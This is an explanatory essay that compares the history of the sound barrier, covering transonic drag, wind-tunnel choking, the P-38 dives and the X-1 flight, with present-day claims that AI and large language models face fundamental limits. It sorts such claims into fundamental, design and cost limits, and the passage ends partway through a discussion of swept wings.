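# The sound barrier and predicted limits on AI: how often engineering has overturned claims of a technical ceiling

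## What a claim of a fundamental limit says and how to score it

The sound barrier is the popular name for the steep rise in air resistance and the loss of control that aircraft meet as they approach the speed of sound. In the 1930s and 1940s, many people described it as a wall that no aircraft could pass. A piloted aircraft flew faster than sound in 1947, and the episode is now a common example of people mistaking a hard engineering problem for a law of nature.

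Researchers and commentators now make similar claims about artificial intelligence (AI). Some say the field's main method has reached its limit, and others say certain errors will persist however large the systems grow. The sound barrier is weak evidence against these claims, because it is a single case that people remember because the prediction failed. A patent examiner who rejects a perpetual-motion machine is also claiming a technical limit, and that claim has been right every time so far. Lists of famous failures leave out claims that came true, so they can't be used to estimate how often such claims fail.

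A limit claim is a statement that a technology cannot pass some level of performance, whatever engineers do. Before working out how often such claims fail, we need to sort them by their basis, because the same wording can rest on physics, the limitations of one design, or price.

### Fundamental, design and cost limits

A fundamental limit follows from a law of nature or a theorem and holds for every design that meets its stated assumptions. For example, heating a litre of water from 20 to 100 degrees Celsius takes about 335 kilojoules of heat in any kettle. That doesn't set the same minimum for electricity, because a heat pump could draw some of the heat from the kitchen air.

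A design limit applies to one kind of design, and a different design can avoid it. An old-fashioned light bulb glows because its tungsten wire is hot. Tungsten melts at about 3,400 degrees Celsius, so the wire can never get hot enough to turn most of its power into visible light. An LED makes light without a hot wire, so tungsten's melting point doesn't limit it.

A cost limit is a level that engineers can pass but few customers will pay to pass. In home computers, for example, Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because its heat was so concentrated that it needed awkward cooling (Markov 2014, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*). Manufacturers mostly stopped trying to raise clock speeds and instead put several processors on each chip.

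One technology can face all three, at different distances. Markov, a computer engineer, found that engineers often get around the limits of a particular technology, while limits derived from first principles tend to be very far off: "Reasonably tight limits are rare." In two estimates from basic physics, Moore's law, the periodic doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could continue for another 150 and 600 years. The chip industry's consensus at the time was 10 to 20 years. Both physical bounds could be correct and still be too distant to help anyone plan a factory.

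Aviation shows the reverse, a cost limit below a technical barrier that engineers have already broken. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that airliners still cruise well below the speed of sound, for fuel efficiency among other reasons. The comparison with aviation therefore gives some support to sceptics about AI as well as to optimists. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar costs in AI, where they think developers can always find more data, but at a rising price.

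### Terms from flight and from machine learning

Drag is the air's resistance to an aircraft's motion. An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the local speed of sound, so Mach 1 is the speed of sound. The speed of sound depends on temperature. It is about 343 metres per second in mild air at sea level and about 295 metres per second in the cold air 11 kilometres up. At that altitude, a jet at Mach 0.85 flies at about 900 kilometres per hour.

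Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so parts of the flow go faster than sound before the aircraft does. Engineers call the range where slower and faster flow exist side by side, from about Mach 0.8 to 1.2, transonic. Where the fast air slows down again, it usually does so abruptly, across a thin front called a shock wave, where the pressure jumps. The shock wave takes energy from the aircraft and can make the air behind it break away from the wing and turn unsteady. The drag rise is the rapid growth of air resistance as shock waves form near Mach 1.

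Most current claims of a limit on AI concern large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities, and large models have billions of them. In training, a computer runs the model on a large amount of text and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next.

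Loss is the usual measure of prediction error. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, and researchers average it over a long text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A model that predicted every token with certainty and was always right would have a loss of zero, but ordinary text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model's loss would stay above zero.

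The transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, performs a fixed number of processing stages for each new token. Writing intermediate text before the answer, called chain of thought, gives a model more steps of computation than replying immediately.

Scaling means improving a model by training it with more parameters, data and computation. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to those quantities. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that such a formula describes only how well a model predicts the next word, while users care about which tasks it can do, and that no comparable regularity governs when new abilities appear. A ceiling on loss is therefore a separate claim from a ceiling on ability, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the other.

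### "Not yet", "not this way" and "never"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of current AI methods, told a conference in Dubai that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not arrive in 2027, according to *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. AGI has no agreed definition, but one version is AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as any human. Once somebody fixes a definition, anyone can check the forecast at the end of 2027. AGI arriving that year would show that Marcus misjudged the pace, but its absence would not show whether it is possible in 2028 or 2040.

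A forecast that is merely too slow should therefore not count as a claim of impossibility. An engineer in 1940 who expected the first supersonic flight in 1960 would have been thirteen years off but right that aircraft could do it. Including such forecasts would inflate the number of failed limit claims. Dated forecasts can also be too optimistic. The chip industry's roadmap once expected 10-gigahertz processors at a stage of manufacturing where, Markov notes, processors reached only 3 to 4 gigahertz.

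A "not this way" claim rules out one method of achieving a result but leaves open whether another could work. If someone had claimed in 1946 that no propeller aircraft would pass Mach 1 in level flight, the 1947 flight would not have disproved it, because that aircraft had a rocket engine.

The best-known AI claims of this sort come from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Brown University (2026) reported that LeCun regards the language-model approach as essentially a dead end and wants systems with a "world model" that predicts what will happen after an action. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes how he left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that is building such systems, so he presumably thinks human-level AI is possible.

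LeCun's wording has varied, and the variations matter for scoring:

- At the CES trade show he ruled out human-level intelligence for language models of "the type that we know today", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. This fixes a design.
- In a May 2025 interview, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, the target was "just scaling up LLMs". This fixes a method of improvement, and a language model with some substantial new ingredient would fall outside it.
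- In November 2026 he said that training on text alone would never be enough. This fixes the data, and a model that also learned from video would fall outside it.

IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the arithmetic LeCun gave with the November version. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes and describes as nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, has also taken in roughly 100 terabytes. The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that the two quantities are similar. The claim that training on text alone will "never" produce human-level intelligence needs a further premise, that text captures too narrow and abstract a slice of the world to teach physical and causal intuition,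 and counting bytes cannot establish that.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". This claim is also about one route to AGI, and it allows a small chance that the route will work.

A "never" claim in the full sense covers every design. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed "regardless of scale or architecture". The ceiling is the ratio

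R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the request, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty which the request X removes. The proof rests on a standard result of information theory: processing a message can lose information about something but cannot create it. Someone who asks for a poem that their sister will like, and gives no hint of her taste, has left out something that no amount of computation will restore.

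How much this rules out depends on the task. In arithmetic, formal proof and fully specified programming, the request determines the answer, so R* equals 1 and the ceiling is perfect performance. For factual questions, Majumdar shows that extra context, such as documents retrieved from a database, raises the ceiling. A permanent gap remains only where correctness depends on subjective factors with no fixed value, as in creative writing.

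*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)* goes further and uses theorems to argue that five limitations, including hallucination (fluent false statements) and degraded reasoning, persist as models are scaled up. Yet its conclusion recommends better-grounded architectures and interventions in the system around the model. These recommendations make sense only if some of the five limitations come partly from design.

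Some claims fit none of these wordings. Marcus published an article titled "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, and he wrote in Fortune (2025) that he always knew the returns from scaling "couldn't last forever". Taken alone, neither phrase includes a level of performance or a date. Both sides can keep claiming to be right until someone specifies which measurement should stop improving, and at what level.

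### Four verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned | Someone did the thing said to be impossible, under the conditions in the claim | No aircraft can fly faster than sound |
| Bypassed | The bound stayed true, but people reached the goal by dropping one of its assumptions | Light cannot print chip features much finer than its wavelength allows |
| Held | The bound has withstood serious attempts to pass it | No program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop |
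| Open | The evidence does not yet settle the claim | Training on text alone cannot produce human-level AI |

Chip printing shows why "bypassed" needs its own row. Manufacturers print circuits by shining laser light through a patterned mask. The smallest spot a lens can focus light to depends on the wavelength. For the industry's 193-nanometre laser, the formula seemed to put the smallest feature at about 69 nanometres, which would have ruled out 65-nanometre chips. Yet manufacturers used the same laser for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations and later for 14-nanometre chips. Markov explains that they did this partly by lighting the mask at an angle and deliberately distorting its pattern, so that the blur produced the intended shape. The optics that limit the spot size did not change, but engineers dropped the assumption that a mask must look like the pattern it prints.

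A single theorem can also receive two verdicts, depending on what someone claimed because of it. Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop has held since the 1930s. But Markov remarks that programmers who review each other's code routinely determine this for particular programs. If someone had inferred from Turing's proof that nobody could usefully check software for endless loops, that inference would have been bypassed.

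A single success under the right conditions overturns a claim that something can never be done, but no number of failures proves the claim, since the next design might work. A score of "held" is therefore only as strong as the attempts behind it, unless a theorem or a law of nature supports the claim. Scoring also has to use the claim's original wording. Otherwise a sceptic can narrow the claim after a success, and an optimist can count a workaround as a refutation.

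### Five kinds of evidence

Historical cases can show how often past claims of a limit failed and what the failures had in common, if the count also includes the limits that held. Only a mathematical proof can show that designs nobody has built yet will never pass a limit, and it covers only the designs that fit its assumptions.

Controlled tests can show what a particular model did on a particular task, but it is easy to generalize too far from them. Research on "impossible languages", which break the constraints that make human languages learnable, is an example. Earlier studies trained small models such as GPT-2, with millions of parameters, to test whether they could learn these languages. *Scaling Makes It Possible (2026)* found that models with billions of parameters did significantly better. The earlier results may well be correct for small models, but they could not establish a limit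 for larger ones.

Measured trends can show how much improvement each additional unit of data or computation has produced, but not when that improvement will end. Narayanan and Kapoor point to processor clock speeds and aircraft speeds, which stopped rising without any sign in the earlier trend. Scored forecasts can show whether the people who predict AI progress have tended to expect too much or too little by a given date, which tests their judgment about pace.

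## What engineers knew about flight near the speed of sound before 1947

The people who measured airflow near the speed of sound mostly disagreed with those who described it as a wall. A photograph from 1887 showed a bullet flying faster than sound, and by 1926 two American physicists had tested wing shapes in a supersonic jet of air. But engineers who doubted that aircraft would go much faster had some good reasons: nobody had reliable drag figures for the range around Mach 1, aircraft engines were far too weak to push through it, and by 1941 fast fighters were going out of control well below it.

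### Bullets, propellers and the drag rise

In *The High-Speed Frontier*, Becker (1980) credits the British scientist Benjamin Robins with being the first to notice the drag rise. In the 1740s, Robins fired projectiles from guns into a ballistic pendulum, a heavy hanging target whose swing shows how fast the projectile was moving. He found that air resistance followed one law at lower speeds and a steeper one at higher speeds, with the change coming at nearly the speed of sound. In 1887 the physicist Ernst Mach, after whom the Mach number is named, showed the Academy of Sciences in Vienna his photograph of a supersonic bullet, with shock waves visible at its nose and tail.

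Bullets prove that a solid object can move through air faster than sound, but they are much weaker evidence about aircraft. A bullet gets all its speed from the gun and doesn't need to generate lift or stay under a pilot's control.

Aircraft designers first met the problem in propellers, whose tips move much faster than the aircraft. Aircraft of the First World War usually flew at less than 125 miles per hour (mph), yet some of their propeller tips exceeded the speed of sound, which is about 760 mph at sea level. In 1918 Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales, who worked on propellers for the US Army in Ohio, built a wind tunnel that could reach 465 mph and used it to test six aerofoils, the cross-sectional shapes of wings and propeller blades.

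Anderson, in *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier*, reproduces Caldwell and Fales's most striking graph. With the aerofoil tilted at eight degrees to the oncoming air, lift dropped abruptly at 350 mph, less than half the speed of sound. Caldwell and Fales called this the "critical speed". Drag also rose steeply. They had handled air density incorrectly, which made their lift and drag coefficients about 10 percent too low at the higher speeds, but the drop in lift was much too large for that error to explain. They also found that thin aerofoils had a higher critical speed than thick ones, so a designer could postpone the trouble by changing the aerofoil's shape.

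Sylvanus Reed, an American inventor of metal propellers, wrote that aeronautical engineers had a "tradition" of a critical point for propeller tips near the speed of sound, "indicating a physical limit". The only evidence he could find for it was a British test of thick wooden blades with blunt edges. In the early 1920s, Reed made metal propellers whose outer sections were only about 4 percent as thick as they were wide, and ran them with the tips moving at up to nearly one and a half times the speed of sound. The relation between thrust and torque hardly changed around the speed of sound and worsened only slightly above it.

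Thick blades did much worse. In 1923 the British researchers G. P. Douglas and R. McK. Wood tested a wooden propeller with tips 10 percent thick, and its efficiency fell from 0.67 to 0.36 as tip speed rose to Mach 1.08. Most later researchers cited Douglas and Wood and overlooked Reed. Becker thinks this was partly because Reed's report had a misleading title and little data.

Lyman Briggs and Hugh Dryden, physicists at the US Bureau of Standards, made the next measurements for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government research agency that NASA later absorbed. At the end of 1923 they put aerofoils in the jet from a large industrial compressor, which reached about Mach 0.95 and left both men temporarily deaf. They then built a smaller apparatus, with a jet two inches across, that reached Mach 1.08.

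To test an aerofoil in the small air jet, engineers made seven copies of it and drilled pressure holes in different places on each, which gave them readings at 13 points. Above the critical speed, the pressure on the upper surface rose sharply between a third and a half of the way back, then stayed almost level to the rear edge. Engineers knew that pattern from ordinary stalling, when a wing tilts too steeply and the air breaks away from its upper surface, but here it appeared even when the aerofoil was not tilted. Oil painted on the models confirmed that the flow was separating.

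Briggs and Dryden also found that the drag coefficient, which is drag after allowing for speed, air density and wing area, peaked between Mach 0.95 and 1.08. Projectiles showed the same pattern. Their 1926 report therefore showed that the drag of an aerofoil near Mach 1 was large but finite. The measurements were not accurate enough for designing aircraft, because nobody knew how much the edges of the jet distorted the flow around the model.

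### How a shock wave separates the flow

Briggs and Dryden had shown that the air broke away from the wing but not why. In 1934 John Stack and Eastman Jacobs, at the NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia, traced the cause to shock waves. At Jacobs's suggestion they used a schlieren system, an arrangement of lenses that shows differences in air density as light and dark areas. In the first trial, on a half-inch cylinder, shock waves appeared when the air in the tunnel was moving at only 0.6 times the speed of sound. Theodore Theodorsen, the laboratory's leading theorist, wrongly dismissed them as an "optical illusion" because the stream was subsonic. Stack and Jacobs then photographed a shock wave on the upper surface of an aerofoil.

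Their photographs and the earlier pressure measurements fit together as follows:

1. At the critical Mach number, the fastest air over the wing reaches the speed of sound although the aircraft itself is still flying slower.
2. Above that speed, a pocket of supersonic air forms on the wing and ends at a shock wave.
3. Friction has already slowed the thin layer of air next to the wing's surface, which engineers call the boundary layer. This slow air has too little momentum to push into the higher pressure behind the shock, so it comes to a halt and lifts off the surface.
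4. Behind the shock, the air no longer follows the curve of the wing. The wing turns less air downwards, so it produces less lift.
5. A broad, churning wake forms. Pressure on the rear of the wing stays low, when in smooth flow it would recover and push the wing forward, so drag rises. The shock also wastes some energy directly, by heating the air.

In 1944 Dryden commented that the shock directly caused much less loss than the separation of air from the wing. This was encouraging for designers, since a thinner or better-shaped wing can weaken the shock or keep the air attached.

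Stack, Lindsey and Littell (1938), in *The Compressibility Burble and the Effect of Compressibility on Pressures and Forces*, photographed the flow over an aerofoil while measuring the pressure at 54 points on it. They identified the shock as the source of the extra drag, but added that a complete understanding would require much more experimentation. By then Jacobs had derived a relation between the lowest pressure on an aerofoil in a slow airstream and its critical Mach number. Designers could use it to estimate from low-speed tests the speed at which compressibility would start to cause problems for a wing. Jacobs had presented this work, along with the photographs, to most of the world's leading aerodynamicists at a conference in Rome in the autumn of 1935.

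Tests also made Mach 1 look less forbidding by showing that an aerofoil regained much of its lost lift before reaching that speed. Antonio Ferri, an Italian aerodynamicist who came to Langley in 1944, brought wind-tunnel measurements that went up to about Mach 0.94. In his measurements, the lift returned at about Mach 0.9. German data later agreed, and early in 1947 Langley researchers measured the pressures on an aerofoil at Mach 1 itself. At that speed the shocks had moved all the way to the rear edge, and nearly all the air around the aerofoil was supersonic.

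### A formula that gives infinity at Mach 1

The idea of a wall also seems to have support in a formula, the Prandtl-Glauert rule. Hermann Glauert, a British aerodynamicist, published it in 1927, a few years after Ludwig Prandtl had derived it in Germany without publishing it. The rule takes the lift coefficient of a thin wing at low speed, C₀, and corrects it for the way air compresses at Mach number M:

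C = C₀ / √(1 − M²)

At Mach 1 the denominator is zero, so the predicted lift coefficient is infinite. This infinity results from what the derivation leaves out and isn't physical.

A thin wing disturbs the air only slightly. Glauert's simplified equation for that disturbance is

(1 − M²) φₓₓ + φᵧᵧ = 0

where φ is a function whose slopes give the small changes in air velocity, x runs along the stream and y runs across it. Stretching the x axis by the right amount turns this into the equation for slow flow, and undoing the stretch produces the factor 1/√(1 − M²). But a more complete equation has a larger bracket. In air, near Mach 1, it is approximately

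1 − M² − 2.4M²(u/U)

where u/U is the fraction by which the wing speeds up the local air. Because u/U is small, the linear theory drops the last term. The table shows the size of that term if the wing speeds up the air by 10 percent.

| Mach number | Factor 1/√(1 − M²) | Term kept, 1 − M² | Term dropped, 2.4M² × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
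| 0.99 | 7.09 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

At Mach 0.5 the dropped term is less than a tenth of the one kept, so the approximation is good. At Mach 0.9, where the local air reaches the speed of sound, the two are equal and cancel. At Mach 0.99 the dropped term is about twelve times as large as the one kept. At Mach 1 the kept term is zero, which is why the linear equation gives an infinity.

The rule also concerns lift rather than drag. Taken literally, it gives a wing infinite lift at Mach 1, but Caldwell and Fales had already measured lift falling. Infinite drag appears in a different linear theory, which Jakob Ackeret developed in the late 1920s for thin wings moving faster than sound. In that theory, drag is proportional to 1/√(M² − 1), so it grows without limit as the aircraft slows towards Mach 1, but the theory fails near Mach 1 for the same reason. Bullets slow down through Mach 1 without meeting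 infinite drag.

Engineers knew before the first supersonic flight that the formula had a limited range. Stack compared it with his tunnel measurements in 1933 and wrote that the theory was accurate enough "only for speeds below the compressibility burble", the NACA's name for the breakdown of the flow. According to Anderson, researchers could not solve the full equations for transonic flow until the 1970s, when they could use supercomputers. So in the 1930s and 1940s engineers had no usable theory of flight through Mach 1, and therefore none that ruled it out.

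### The gap between tunnel data and gunnery data

Without a theory, engineers needed measurements. Gunnery experts had plenty, but for shells rather than wings, and mostly at supersonic speeds. Wind tunnels supplied data for wings at lower speeds, but conventional tunnels stopped working in the transonic range because they choked.

Air flowing through a narrowing passage speeds up until it reaches the speed of sound at the narrowest point. After that, a stronger fan cannot push it through any faster. A model in a wind tunnel narrows the passage, so the air beside the model reaches Mach 1 while the air approaching it is still subsonic, and the tunnel gets stuck at that lower speed. For a tunnel speed of Mach M, the largest share of the tunnel's cross-section that a model can fill is

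1 − M × (6 / (5 + M²))³

A model chokes a wind tunnel at Mach 0.8 if it blocks 3.7 percent of the tunnel's cross-section, at Mach 0.9 if it blocks 0.9 percent, and at Mach 0.95 if it blocks only 0.2 percent. Langley's R. W. Byrne compared results from many models and found that the choking speed depended almost entirely on the model's size and only slightly on its shape. In the laboratory's eight-foot tunnel, a wing three feet long and four inches from front to back could in principle have been tested up to about Mach 0.96. A full-size engine housing in the sixteen-foot tunnel would have choked it at about Mach 0.6. Researchers couldn't correct readings from a choked tunnel, because the flow around the model no longer resembled the flow in open air.

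From 1944 the NACA used three substitutes:

- *Dropped bodies.* A B-29 bomber released bomb-shaped models with wings attached from 30,000 feet, and some passed the speed of sound on the way down. They gave little besides drag, but engineers trusted the figures enough to estimate how much power a transonic aircraft would need. Von Kármán, the director of aeronautics at Caltech, worried that the models' acceleration might distort the results, so the researchers dropped identical models of different weights and found that the effect was negligible.
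- *Wing-flow tests.* Robert Gilruth of Langley mounted a tiny wing upright on the wing of a P-51 fighter. When the fighter dived to about Mach 0.81, the air over its own wing became supersonic, and the little wing stood in that faster stream. The air there could reach Mach 1.4, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mach 1*.
- *Rocket models.* Crews on the Virginia coast fired instrumented wings on rockets. Each launch destroyed the model, and they used up 386 of them from 1947 to 1949.

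These methods did not always give the same results. In 1946, after manufacturers asked about the discrepancies, Langley set up a group to investigate. The group attributed some differences in the drag of straight wings to the different scales of the tests. For complete aircraft shapes, it found similar general trends but large differences that it could not explain. Nine months later it had no new conclusions. Just before the first supersonic flight, designers knew roughly how drag changed through Mach 1 but could be badly wrong about the drag of a particular aircraft.

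The lasting solution to choking was to cut slots in the tunnel walls, parallel to the airflow. Solid walls squeeze the air that a model pushes aside, while slots let some of it spread outwards and return further downstream. The Langley physicist Ray Wright worked out the arrangement just after the war (Corneliussen, *The Transonic Wind Tunnel and the NACA Technical Culture*). By 1947 a small pilot tunnel was running smoothly at speeds slightly above that of sound. But Langley had not yet converted its large tunnels, so the slotted tunnel came too late for the designers of the first supersonic aircraft.

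### The P-38 dives

Pilots reached speeds near that of sound before researchers could take measurements there. No fighter of the early 1940s could get near the speed of sound in level flight, but a heavy, streamlined one could get close enough in a dive for shock waves to form on its wings. The Lockheed P-38, a twin-engined American fighter, was the first to run into serious trouble. Above a certain speed, its controls felt locked and its nose dropped further, steepening the dive even as the pilot pulled back.

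In November 1941 the Lockheed test pilot Ralph Virden died in a P-38 during a dive test. Accounts of the crash differ. Anderson writes that Virden could not pull the aircraft out of its dive. According to Smithsonian magazine, the trouble began at Mach 0.675, and Virden used special tabs that Lockheed had fitted to strengthen the tail controls. The tabs were so powerful that the pull-out tore the tail off. Both accounts begin with a shock wave on the wing. Lockheed's engineers had expected some difficulty of this kind, but their wind tunnel was too slow to show where the forces would act or how large they would be.

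Lockheed consulted several aerodynamicists, including von Kármán, and according to Anderson only Stack diagnosed the fault correctly. A wing produces lift by pushing air down, and on the P-38 that air flowed over the tail. When the shock wave made the flow separate from the wing, the wing lost lift and pushed less air down. The air then met the tail at a steeper upward angle, which gave the tail more lift, so the tail rose and the nose dropped. As the dive steepened, the aircraft gained speed and the separation got worse.

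Stack proposed a small flap under the wing, which the pilot would extend when the trouble started. The flap restored some of the wing's lift, and with it the downward flow over the tail, so the pilot could pull out of the dive. Many people wrongly assumed that it worked as a brake. The NACA also suggested a tail whose whole horizontal surface could move, but Lockheed had almost 700 P-38s on order and no time to redesign them. The flap worked well enough that manufacturers fitted it to several other aircraft, including the P-47 fighter and two early American jets.

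The flap raised the speed at which the danger began but did not remove it. Other aircraft ran into trouble at quite different speeds. A Spitfire reached about Mach 0.89 in a British test dive in 1944, while the P-51's limit was about Mach 0.85. A wall at the speed of sound would have stopped them all at the same Mach number. But this evidence was much clearer afterwards than at the time. Early P-47s, P-39s and Helldiver bombers broke apart in dives, and von Kármán later remembered designers around 1941 as "rather frantic".

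### Who believed in a wall

The phrase "the sound barrier" seems to have come from a misunderstanding. In 1935 the British aerodynamicist W. F. Hilton was showing a journalist around the high-speed experiments at the National Physical Laboratory when he pointed to a graph of drag and said, "See how the resistance of a wing shoots up like a barrier". The next morning, leading newspapers wrote about "the sound barrier". Hilton told this story in a 1966 article, three decades later, so the exact wording may be misremembered. His graph showed a steep rise in drag, but many people came to believe that no aircraft could ever fly faster than sound.

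Anderson holds that most engineers knew the speed of sound was not an absolute limit, although they were unsure how high drag would rise and had only weak engines to overcome it. Howard Wolko, who had helped design a later supersonic aircraft, was more emphatic about the barrier when he told Smithsonian magazine, "I don't think any serious engineer ever thought there was one". Both were looking back after others had solved the problem. Some records and recollections from within the profession are less flattering. Reed reported a tradition among engineers that the speed of sound was a physical limit, though he was writing about propeller tips and went on to show that the tradition was mistaken.

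John Becker, whose history is the main first-hand account of this work, joined Langley in 1936. On his second day, his supervisor told him that the probable upper limit for aircraft was about 550 mph, because beyond that speed the rise in drag would be "like throwing out an anchor". That is Mach 0.72 at sea level or about Mach 0.83 in the cold air at high altitude. The laboratory aimed to help designers get as close to this limit as possible, and perhaps slightly past it. Becker later called this aim shortsighted because it kept the NACA from working on new engines and unusual aircraft shapes.

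Stack was more hopeful about speed than most. In 1933, when the world record was just over 400 mph, he sketched a streamlined propeller aircraft with a 2,300-horsepower engine and calculated that it could reach 566 mph. He sent a hand-drawn graph of the result to a meeting of the NACA's main committee, but the agency found no one to build the aircraft. Becker gives 525 mph for the racing-type design and says it had little influence on Stack's colleagues because it was so unlike any practical aircraft. Both figures were well below the speed of sound. Even in 1942, when Stack was pressing for a special research aircraft, he wanted it to explore speeds only up to about Mach 0.9.

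Engineers had good reason to be cautious because of the engine power required. To fly supersonically, an aircraft needs more thrust than the peak drag in the transonic range, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Transonic Flow* explains. At a given altitude, the power needed is proportional to the drag coefficient times the cube of the speed. Going from 400 to 700 mph multiplies the cube of the speed by 5.4, and engineers in 1940 expected the drag coefficient to rise about tenfold. An aircraft that needed 2,000 horsepower at 400 mph would then need more than 100,000 at 700 mph, and its propeller would also be losing efficiency.

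Piston engines could not have supplied that much power. Cylinder size limits the volume of air a piston engine can take in, so its peak power hardly increases as the aircraft flies faster. Becker concluded that the transonic barrier was "as much a piston engine barrier as an aerodynamic barrier". In the terms used for scoring limit claims, this was a severe design limit.

Theodore von Kármán wrote in *Compressibility Effects in Aerodynamics* (1941) that the aeronautical engineer was "pounding hard on the closed door" to supersonic flight and that each further gain in speed was harder to achieve than the last. He did not present the barrier as permanent, and he hoped that mathematical theory could help designers avoid losing efficiency too early.

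The public claim that no aircraft could fly faster than sound was therefore much stronger than the measurements supported, and the flight of October 1947 overturned it. Langley's figure of 550 mph is a better example of how competent people misjudge a limit. Langley derived it from real drag data but assumed that aircraft would have piston engines and conventional shapes. As Becker reports the claim, it did not include that assumption, so it counts as overturned too. If the assumption had been stated, the claim would have been reasonable for that kind of aircraft.

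A few days after the 1947 flight, Dryden, by then the NACA's director of research, told its main committee that there was clearly "no upper limit to the possible speed of aircraft". Corneliussen calls this a complete reversal of the agency's cautious belief before the war. Becker's view had changed three years earlier, when the Army sent its first jet to Langley for a demonstration. He stood beside the runway as it flew past at nearly 400 mph. This was no faster than a good propeller fighter, but he realised that a jet engine could supply the power to go through the transonic range.

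## How aircraft passed the speed of sound and what it still costs

The first aircraft to fly faster than sound, the Bell X-1, had a rocket engine, although the NACA had wanted a jet. Anderson describes a dispute between the NACA, which knew most about high-speed airflow, and the US Army, which was paying. Stack's group at Langley had designed a small jet that would take off from a runway, carry many instruments and work up to Mach 1 gradually over many flights. Ezra Kotcher, the Army engineer behind the project, had worked on a rocket fighter in 1943 and was convinced that the research aircraft needed a rocket too. The Army also wanted to pass Mach 1 early in the programme to show that it was possible.

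### Thrust, drag and control

The X-1's rocket produced 6,000 pounds of thrust from four chambers. Piston engines and jets lose power in thin air, but a rocket carries its own oxygen. The X-1 could therefore make its fastest runs above 40,000 feet, where the air is about a fifth as dense as at sea level and drag at a given speed is correspondingly lower.

The disadvantage was that the engine could run at full thrust for only about two minutes, according to NACA's *Air Force-NACA Conference on XS-1 Flight Research* (1948), a collection of papers on the first results. In that time the aircraft's weight fell from just over 12,000 pounds to about 7,000. A B-29 bomber carried the X-1 to about 20,000 feet and dropped it, which saved the propellant needed to climb that far.

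Even with this engine, the X-1 had little thrust to spare. Bell built one X-1 with a wing whose thickness was 8 percent of its front-to-back width, and another with a 10 percent wing. At 30,000 feet, the aircraft with the thicker wing barely reached Mach 1 at full thrust.

Both wings were thin for their time, when compared with the wing of Stack's fast 1933 design, which was 18 percent thick at the centre. The NACA had pressed Bell for thin wings because its aerofoil tests had shown that shock waves would affect them less. It also asked for a tail 2 percentage points thinner than the wing, so that shock waves would not disrupt both at once. Nobody knew how violent the shaking might be, so Bell built the aircraft to withstand 18 times the force of gravity, compared with 12 for fighters of the day.

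The remaining obstacle was control. An ordinary tail has a fixed front part and a hinged flap, the elevator, at the back. At low speed, moving the elevator changes the pressure over the whole tail, because pressure changes travel forwards through the air at the speed of sound. They can't travel forwards through supersonic air, so once a shock wave forms on the tail, the elevator affects only the small area behind the shock wave.

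Shortly before the first supersonic flight, the Air Force pilot Chuck Yeager pulled back on the controls at about Mach 0.94 and the nose did not rise. The engineer Jack Ridley suggested tilting the entire horizontal tail with the motor that normally made small adjustments to it. The NACA had specified this adjustable tail for such an emergency.

### The flight of 14 October 1947

The B-29 released the X-1 over the California desert at 10:26 a.m., at 250 mph. Yeager lit the rocket and climbed. He had no wind-tunnel data above Mach 0.85, so he shut down two of the four chambers and tested the controls as the Mach meter passed 0.95. He began to level off at 40,000 feet and relit one chamber. The meter moved through 0.98 and 0.99 to 1.02, paused, and jumped to 1.06, or about 700 mph at 43,000 feet. The aircraft did not shake violently, and Yeager kept control throughout.

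Three of the X-1's rocket chambers would have given about 4,500 pounds of thrust, which at 700 mph equals about 8,400 horsepower. Engineers in 1940 could easily have calculated that a conventional fighter would need more than 100,000 horsepower. The X-1 needed far less because it was small, had thin wings and flew in thin air.

The pause in the meter's reading was probably an instrument error. A Mach meter compares two air pressures, and Milton McLaughlin of the NACA later found that the X-1's wing disturbed one of them. Just above Mach 1, a sensor mounted ahead of the wing measured the surrounding pressure as higher than it was, so the indicated Mach number was too low. At about Mach 1.03, the shock wave in front of the wing moved back past the sensor, and most of the error suddenly disappeared. Yeager's meter used a sensor on the nose, where the shock wave ahead of the fuselage could have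 had the same effect.

By May 1948 five pilots had flown the two aircraft faster than sound, for a total of 16 minutes. These flights ruled out a fluke but did not show that a supersonic aircraft could be useful. The X-1 was unlikely to reach its test speed if it took off from the ground, and it glided back to land with empty tanks.

### Swept wings

The X-1 had straight wings. Most later fast aircraft have wings that slope backwards, because this delays the drag rise.

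Imagine a very long wing of constant shape in a stream of air. If someone slides the wing along its own length, the pressure on it does not change, apart from the effects of friction. Only the part of the airflow that crosses the wing at right angles to its leading edge affects the pressure. For an aircraft at Mach number M, with wings swept back by an angle Λ, that part has the Mach number

Mₙ = M × cos Λ

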